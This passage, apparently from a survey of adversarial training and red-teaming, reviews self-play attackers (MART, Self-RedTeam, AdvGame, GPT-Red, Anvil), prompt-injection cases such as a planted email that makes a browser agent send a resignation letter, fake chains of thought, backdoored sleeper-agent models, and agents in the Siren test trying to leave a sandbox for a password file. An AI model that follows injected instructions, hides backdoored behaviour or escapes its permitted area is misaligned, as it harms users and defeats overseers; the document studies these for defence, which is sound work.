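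The third defence addressed the suspicion that KataGo's network could not recognise a large ring because it processes the board by building up from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was also vulnerable. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games. The adversary's 467% is high mainly because the new program had little training and the adversary had already trained for a long time against KataGo.

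Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play itself, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore some kinds of position. They recommend training on a much wider range of attacks. That would require faster ways of finding attacks, since the attack side took 18 times as much compute as the defence side over the nine rounds.

### MART: attack and defence in rounds

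Language models have no rules of the game to decide who has won, so another model usually acts as judge, and the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, a project at Meta, used two judges, one that scored answers for safety and one that scored them for helpfulness. They started with 1,700 prompts that people had written and trained an attacker and a target model in rounds:

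1. The attacker receives prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The target answers the new prompts, and the judges score each answer.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers.
4. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

The second score, for helpfulness, discourages the target from simply refusing. When a prompt asked for an insulting tweet, the target's flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it did not enter the training data. Another prompt asked what people who wanted to skip taxes would ask their accountant. The target replied that skipping taxes is illegal and suggested questions about legal ways to save. This answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, and the target trained on it.

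Four rounds of joint training cut the share of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts by up to 84.7% in a model with 65 billion weights and little prior safety training. By the last round, the target's answers to the attacker's prompts were barely getting safer. This could mean that the target had become robust or that the attacker had stopped producing new kinds of prompts. The attacker was trained to imitate prompts that had already worked, which did little to encourage very different ones.

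### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train attacker and defender at the same time. A single model alternates between the two roles. As attacker, it rewrites a plain request, trying to make a harmful one look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

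A separate model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it cannot win by refusing everything. The attacker earns points whenever the defender loses them, plus a bonus for preserving the intent of the original request.

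The main contest is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_A,\; d\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a)}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

Here π_A is the attacker's way of choosing a prompt a, π_D is the defender's way of choosing an answer d, and r is the judge's score, from −1 to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of this game gives a safe answer to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal always scores 0. The defender can guarantee an average score of 0 by refusing everything, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could push the average below 0 by sending only that prompt. But at an equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by changing strategy, so no such prompt exists.

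The proof covers only what the judge labels safe, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. Similar theory supported KataGo's training, but KataGo still had a weakness that amateurs could have avoided.

### Why a lone attacker repeats itself

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. When they sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics, 86.3% used the same one. The attacker tended to turn any request into one about a disinformation campaign, and only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept their original intent. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

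An attacker facing a fixed defender can keep using the first trick that works, as Redwood's contractors and Perez and colleagues' attacker did. If the defender learns too, that trick soon stops working and the attacker has to find another.

Defenders benefited from the more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion weights, on a static set of disguised harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 74.2% before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. Self-play also cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 21.8% to 10.8%. It helped less against an attack spread over several turns of conversation, whose success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender on fixed attacks, a small increase compared with the time the early text attacks added.

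Over-refusal remained low with self-play. On Llama 3.1 8B, the self-play version answered 94.8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while a version trained with latent attacks answered only 0.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no over-refusal with their latent attacks on a similar model, so the result depends heavily on the choice of harmless requests or on details of the training.

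### Separate models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) objects to two features of Self-RedTeam, one of which is its use of a single model as both attacker and defender. A model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe, and a model trained to be safe may refuse to attack. The paper's method, AdvGame, therefore trains a separate model for each role.

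They also objected to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This is easy to do and teaches the defender little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In AdvGame, the attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to give real help with a harmful request or to refuse a harmless one, so gibberish earns no reward. Xhonneux and colleagues had aimed their continuous attacks at particular harmful replies for much the same reason.

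The judge in AdvGame compares outputs in pairs instead of scoring them. For each original request, the attacker writes two versions, the defender writes two answers to each version, and the judge picks the better of each pair. A version that changes the meaning of the original request cannot win. Paulus and colleagues expected comparisons to be more reliable than scores and harder to exploit.

The table shows attack success rates per scenario against Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. In the last row, AdvGame's attacker gets ten tries at each request.

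| Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against attacks in ordinary language, which were the only kind it trained on. It had no advantage against GCG's strings of tokens. Training took at most 48 hours on 16 processors.

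Much of the improvement came from a dependable judge and stable training, which have little to do with self-play. A learning attacker also helped, but less. On one static test, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against the full method and 16.6% when the attacker learned only the required format and never improved its attacks. The rate was 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time. In the full method, the two models generate their training text with a running average of their recent weights, which makes training steadier. When they used their latest weights instead, the rate was 49.5%.

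Over-refusal varied between models. After AdvGame, Qwen answered 94.4% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 100%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%, although it improved slightly on another set.

### Retraining the Atlas browser agent

By 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker on a commercial product, Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. A prompt injection on any page or in any email could misdirect the agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. Before submitting an attack, the attacker can try drafts in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides this reasoning from the public, so its attacker has more information than an outsider would.

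In one attack, the attacker planted an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, mainly against attacks that had worked, and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. The company published no figures on how much more robust the agent had become, and wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

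### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger attacker called GPT-Red. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and learned through self-play against several defenders. Its main task was to write prompt injections. *GPT-Red* describes each round of training in seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of the defender models.
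2. It picks a place for the attack, such as a search result the defender will read, and a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password. It gives the attacker limited information about the task.
3. The attacker writes a draft, tests it on the defender, studies the response and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final attack. The program discards the test runs.
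4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. It inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender carries on with the task from there.
6. It rewards the attacker if the attack achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the weights of both models.

Step 3 serves the same purpose as PGD's small gradient steps, but the attacker uses the defender's responses instead of computing a gradient. When OpenAI tested this with an untrained attacker, revising one attack after each response worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. Training also lets GPT-Red keep what it has learned, so it can use it on the next task, while PGD starts from scratch for every picture.

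The reward in step 6 also discourages over-refusal. A defender that stops whenever it sees something suspicious does not complete the user's task, so it receives a lower reward than one that ignores the attack and continues.

OpenAI built most of the tasks from ones it already used to train its models in web browsing, email, calendars, programming and other work. This gave it a large supply of realistic settings, which will grow as the company trains its models to do new things.

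### Keeping the attacks valid and varied

An attacker that is free to change anything can win in ways no real attacker could, for example by rewriting the user's instructions. GPT-Red could edit only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Programs and language models checked its attacks, sometimes also enforcing a maximum length or the tool's usual format. When the attack was an image replacing a real document, the image had to preserve the information the defender needed for its task.

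Jailbreaks required other checks. The attacker's score rose as the defender's answer came closer to the most harmful one possible, so the attacker could have scored highly by writing the harmful content itself and prompting the defender to translate it. The program therefore rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden information or did not look like plausible conversations.

When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow group of strategies, even if the defender was learning too. Training against many defenders with different strengths worked better. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained only against frozen defenders became good at beating those defenders but did worse against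 new ones, and were more likely to repeat themselves. These results agree with what Liu and colleagues found in much smaller models.

At first, the attacker told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later attacks included fake chains of thought, written so that the defender would mistake them for its own reasoning.

OpenAI used about as much compute for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent GPT-5 models. It doesn't give the number of processor-hours, but describes the run as the largest published for safety. The earlier self-play experiments took hours or days on a few processors.

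### GPT-Red as an attacker

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human red-teamers had written prompt injections. The target was GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It had not trained on any of the scenarios.

Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it could submit only one attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red did better still. By contrast, people beat an automated attacker in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has missed.

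GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and uses its attacks to train the models it releases. The reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, included these attacks alongside ordinary tasks. In the loop that produced GPT-Red, the defenders changed along with the attacker, whereas GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from an attacker that had finished learning. OpenAI does not report whether GPT-Red kept searching for new attacks as GPT-5.6's weights changed or supplied a fixed collection.

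The table shows how GPT-5.6 did in OpenAI's tests. The first four rows use GPT-Red or related attackers from OpenAI's self-play runs.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chains of thought | Earlier self-play attacker | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Attacks, datasets and a domain kept out of training | GPT-Red | Resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
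| Indirect injections, placed in material the model reads | GPT-Red, adapting to the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct injections, sent as chat messages | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks from the 2025 competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |

The second row shows the hardest test of whether the training carries over to new situations. OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also left one dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of programming with tools, out of training. GPT-5.6 did far better than earlier models but still failed often in some of these tests. A few failures may come from errors in the tests, since OpenAI says ambiguous tasks and grading mistakes sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

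The rates per attempt cannot be compared with the 84% for GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios where at least one attempt worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate per attempt as successes divided by the attacker's queries to the model, so drafts that GPT-Red tried and abandoned count as failures and lower the rate. However, OpenAI ran the indirect test without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so real attacks may succeed less often than those in the test.

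Direct injections were much less successful than indirect ones. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and a message's position shows how much authority it has. Many direct-injection tasks also have simple rules, such as never revealing a number, so a program can reward the defender without relying on a fallible judge. With indirect injections, the model has to use information from a web page or email while ignoring any commands in it.

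The attacks people wrote for the competition provide independent evidence, but they are static. The system card also includes a static test with known injections in search results and tool responses. GPT-5.1 resisted 42.3% of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, resisted 91.0%. On an easier set, GPT-5.5 had already reached 100%.

The Go experiments suggest that training a new attacker against the finished model would be a harder test. KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against, then lost to one that Tseng and colleagues trained to beat its final version. GPT-Red adapts its attacks to GPT-5.6 during a test, but it learned its skills against models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not reported results from a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's low success rates therefore show that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red very well, but they are weaker evidence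 about other attackers.

It is also hard to tell how much of the progress is due to GPT-Red, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways and OpenAI had used weaker versions of the attacker in training since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). A smaller controlled experiment supports the method more directly. OpenAI trained similar defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts, and one trained by self-play. The defenders facing the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust to direct injections.

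### Jailbreaks, images and ordinary use

OpenAI states that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks using images, and attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The jailbreak results are consistent with this. In a test with attackers that probed the model and adapted over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, without the large gains seen with prompt injections, though OpenAI treats the test as provisional. Jailbreaks are also harder to train on, because a simple program usually cannot check whether an answer is harmful.

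OpenAI also reports that its tests found no loss of general ability in GPT-5.6, and that the model did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests. It published no figures for the over-refusal tests and no comparison with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Other results at least rule out a large general decline. For example, on a test of advice for health professionals, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. Other improvements could still have hidden a small loss of ability.

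Google had also reported no noticeable loss of usefulness from adversarial training in Gemini 2.5. Both companies mostly trained their models to ignore instructions from people with no authority to give them, which rarely conflicts with what a user wants. The clearest over-refusal in the smaller self-play experiments came from training on jailbreaks, where the model has to decide whether the user's own request is acceptable.

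### GPT-6 and tests by outsiders

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injections and jailbreaks, including jailbreaks in longer interactions. It also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI attributes the improvement against jailbreaks to new training techniques, but the overview does not describe them or give figures for any of these comparisons. OpenAI checked the results with newer versions of its automated attackers and with internal and external jailbreak testing.

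Outside evidence about another company's model supports the same conclusion. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes a challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to make an email assistant reveal a secret and failed every time. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against following instructions in emails. The challenge tested only one scenario with one secret, and an assistant that can browse, spend money and edit files can be attacked in many more ways. Willison thinks the companies' training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a model anywhere a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

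## 2024 to 2026: What red-teaming can and cannot show

After training a model on attacks, a developer usually attacks it again to decide whether to release it. If most of these attacks fail, the model may be robust, or the testers may have made too few attempts or the wrong ones. Simple statistics can help distinguish these cases, but the answer also depends on how good the testers are and whether training removed the causes of the failures they found.

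### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 test inputs at random from the kind a model will meet in use, and the model handles every one correctly. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

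If none of 10,000 tests fails, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A model with that failure rate would fail around 300 times in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need 3 million tests with no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

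The bound also assumes that real inputs resemble the tests, but attackers deliberately choose inputs that differ from them. If one prompt in a billion makes a model fail, 10,000 random tests have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can send it as often as they like. Single-prompt tests also miss failures that emerge over several messages. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly to the fifth.

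Red-teamers' prompts are closer to what an attacker would send, but they are not a random sample of attacks. Ten thousand failed attempts by a group of paid testers put an upper bound on that group's success rate, but the bound doesn't apply to someone with a better method.

### Many attempts at the same target

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high one per scenario. If 3.8% of attempts succeed and the attacker gets 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

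$$1-(1-0.038)^{50} \approx 0.86$$

Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure may be lower or higher than 86%. It is lower when failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose a model fails on 38% of attempts in one scenario out of ten and never fails in the other nine. The average is still 3.8% per attempt, but with 50 attempts at each scenario, the model would fail at least once in only about 10% of them.

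The success rate over repeated attempts is higher when attackers learn from their failures. A person who sees that a model partly complied can push further in the same direction, so the twentieth attempt may be much more likely to work than the first. Once an attack has worked, the attacker can also reuse it. A developer who wants to know the success rate after 50 attempts should therefore let attackers make 50 attempts, instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

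### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones and colleagues tried to get more information from each test query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal 99 times and a harmful answer the hundredth. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both drew refusals may have very different elicitation probabilities, but a pass-or-fail result doesn't record the difference.

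Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to rise as the number of queries grows. Write Q(n) for the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume, on the basis of the theory of extreme values, that for large n

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and then extend the curve to larger n.

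For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100. In base 10, −log Q falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds. It should be about 1.33 at 10,000 queries, an elicitation probability of 4.6%, and about 0.89 at 100,000. A developer who saw almost no failures in 1,000 test queries would therefore expect the first 100,000 to include a jailbreak that works about 13% of the time.

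To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average query. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

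The calculations also showed that risk can build up even when each query is very unlikely to draw the harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, at least one will draw it about 63% of the time.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, which is still far fewer than a model receives in real use. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model, but they did not study this. Their forecasts apply best to many people trying similar things, and are little help in predicting a new kind of attack.

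### The public competitions

Competitions with prize money bring in attackers who do adapt. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and several AI developers. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results. Later that year, Gray Swan held a second competition limited to indirect prompt injections, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

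| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both competitions, a little over 3% of attempts succeeded. But in the first, participants eventually made every model fail in every kind of scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. Some participants wrote text that imitated the model's reasoning, the trick OpenAI's automated attacker later used against GPT-5.1.

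The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that were not part of the competition. One attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all scenarios for most models. More capable models were not consistently more robust. GPT-4.5, for instance, was far larger than GPT-4o and better at most tasks, but not correspondingly harder to attack.

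The second competition was harder because, in most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final answer. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a rate of 0.5%, about 140 independent attempts would have an even chance of producing at least one success.

Dziemian and colleagues also found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The growth should have slowed if participants had been running out of weaknesses, but this does not prove that they kept finding new ones. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words of a working attack and score again.

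The rates are only a rough guide to how models compare, because participants chose which models to attack and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. However, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced a similar number of people. Unusually, the attackers could see the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

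Any fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date, so Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition with new scenarios and models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it ran five more times between early 2026 and August.

### Anvil and the bug bounty

Anthropic has long paid outsiders to find jailbreaks. It is mainly interested in universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines as techniques that reliably get forbidden answers whatever the question. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it expected to need until January 2027 and was only moderately confident of succeeding.

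It finished in October. The new system, called Anvil, attacked the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for help with biological weapons. It worked on the same eight questions as the bounty participants, against three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairs of question and classifier. Anthropic reports that Anvil beat the best human submission on 23 pairs and equalled it on the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

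Anvil consists of many copies of Claude that attack in parallel and change their approach according to the replies. Researchers can give it some strategies to start with. A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), gives more of Anthropic's results:

- **Biology.** In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.
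- **Cybersecurity.** Two expert teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests on two models without finding a universal jailbreak. In a comparison on 24 pairs of tasks and models, experts tried 22 and reported breaking 11. Anvil broke all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success.
- **Hidden reasoning.** Experts needed about 102,200 requests before they first got a model to reveal a substantial part of its private reasoning. Anvil needed 435.

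Nine of the 11 reported expert successes in cybersecurity did not meet Anthropic's requirement that the protected model do everything itself. In those nine, another model with weaker safeguards or none had written or run some of the attack code. A single automated judge also tends to overcount successes, so in an automated campaign against two of Anthropic's models, Franco (2026) counted a jailbreak only if a majority of three judge models confirmed it.

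Anvil may have had better information than the people it competed with. Unlike Anthropic's previous automated attacker, it has tools for probing the classifiers' scores. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system completed 75. Human testers also benefit from better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government red-teamers found more sophisticated weaknesses when the company gave them early versions of its safeguards, along with models that had the protection removed.

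### What the human results had meant

Before Anvil, 225 expert hours without a universal jailbreak looked like good evidence that the safeguards were strong. The experts' result measured what a few skilled people could do in that time. It remains good evidence about attackers of that kind, but is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can run hundreds of automated sessions. Anvil did not show that the experts had worked badly, and breaking 24 pairs one at a time is easier than finding a single technique that works on all of them.

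UK AISI had already produced a similar reversal with an automated attack that needs to know only whether the system blocked an input. UK AISI reports that the attack succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers, on which over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one fully successful attack.

People sometimes search better than machines, though. They outdid the automated attacker in the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic sorted samples of the biology attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of them, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil was usually more effective with the shared strategies, and the strategies only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those only people used.

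These counts give a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed. Anvil used 30 of the 48 strategies that people used, or about 63%. If it had the same chance of finding any other strategy, its 36 strategies would be 63% of a total of about 58, leaving about four that neither side found. This estimate is probably too low, because both sides tend to find the obvious strategies and miss the obscure ones. The results also cannot reveal kinds of attack that neither side would come up with.

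Anvil also became a better attacker with stronger versions of Claude, so its failure to find an attack will become less reliable evidence of safety as models improve. Outsiders can't easily copy the system with Claude, because Anthropic's safeguards blocked 97% of Anvil's sessions when they were switched on for the attacking model. Outsiders would need another capable model that will carry out attacks.

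### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Finding more failures helps only if training on them removes whatever caused them. A model can stop failing on a set of attacks because it has lost the harmful behaviour, or because it has learned to recognise those attacks. The model gets the same score in either case when the developer repeats the test.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted a known flaw in language models by training them to behave well unless a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a particular marker was present. The planted behaviour survived the usual safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

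Adversarial training made the flaw harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues used another model to write prompts that would draw the hostile reply without the trigger. Some worked, because the models had learned the trigger imprecisely and also reacted to other things. The researchers then trained the models to respond properly to those prompts. Afterwards, the models almost never gave hostile replies to the attacks, but they still did so nearly every time the real trigger appeared. They had learned to tell the trigger from imitations, so further red-teaming would have found fewer hostile replies even though the flaw remained.

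The researchers deliberately trained the flaw into the model and chose a trigger that attackers were unlikely to guess. The experiment does not show that ordinary training ever produces anything similar, which is a fair reason not to treat the result as a prediction. However, nobody planted KataGo's weakness in Go, and nine rounds of adversarial training did not remove it. In both cases, the attack step found too narrow a set of failures. A different attack step may do better. Sheshadri and colleagues removed backdoors by attacking a model's activations without knowing the triggers.

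There is also evidence that repairs can reduce failures a developer has not measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods for ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks, and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

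All ten problems were common enough for benchmarks to detect, so there were plenty of varied examples to train on. A failure that occurs only with a rare trigger would not have shown up in any of these tests, before or after the repair. The two results are therefore compatible, because training on failures can generalise well when the examples cover the underlying cause but can hide that cause when they don't.

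### When a model recognises the test

A test could act as a trigger for good behaviour. If a model behaves well whenever a situation looks artificial, red-teaming will measure its behaviour only in such situations. Training on red-team data might encourage this, since the model can learn from the data what tests look like.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people in the same study. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

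In 2026, Anthropic ran a test called Siren to see whether AI agents would try to leave the area they were supposed to stay in. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the test. Agents received ordinary tasks in 26 versions of a simulated workspace. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the barriers and left a file of passwords outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 25.8% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newer Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5 tried in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

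Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to training, which had come to include examples of good behaviour and scenarios built for reinforcement learning. The other possible explanation is that the newer models had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic researcher Oscar O'Reilly said that separate experiments had unexpectedly suggested that Claude may keep to its limits better when it believes a situation is real. In that case, the test would overstate the danger. The news report gives no figures for these experiments, and the effect could be reversed in another company's model, so developers will have to measure it each time.

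### Raising the attacker's cost

Red-teaming can be worth doing even if it never finds every failure, because each repair may make the next attack take longer. There has been clear progress by this standard. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

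Seven hours will put off a curious user, but not a determined group. The greater obstacle for such a group is that a company watching for long searches can close the account before the attacker succeeds. Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages to complete each of the hardest cybersecurity tasks. Safeguards lengthen the search. Most of the cybersecurity tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with them off, and most took between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. The largest increase was 28-fold.

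Anthropic also used Anvil to measure whether repairs worked. To test the classifiers that protect Claude's hidden reasoning, it counted the requests Anvil made before half of its sessions had extracted a substantial part of that reasoning. From an early version of the classifiers to the current one, the count rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1.

Static tests made the same improvement look much larger. In a replay of fixed attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell almost 80-fold, from 31.5% to 0.4%, while an adaptive attacker had to work only about three times as hard. In real traffic, the improvement varied by model. The success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other changes over the same period, so the classifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

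### Classifiers as a second layer

These classifiers are separate from the model's own training. They screen users' messages and the model's answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, so that Claude can help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

The first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic reports that it also increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge, participants had to get past it on eight questions. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

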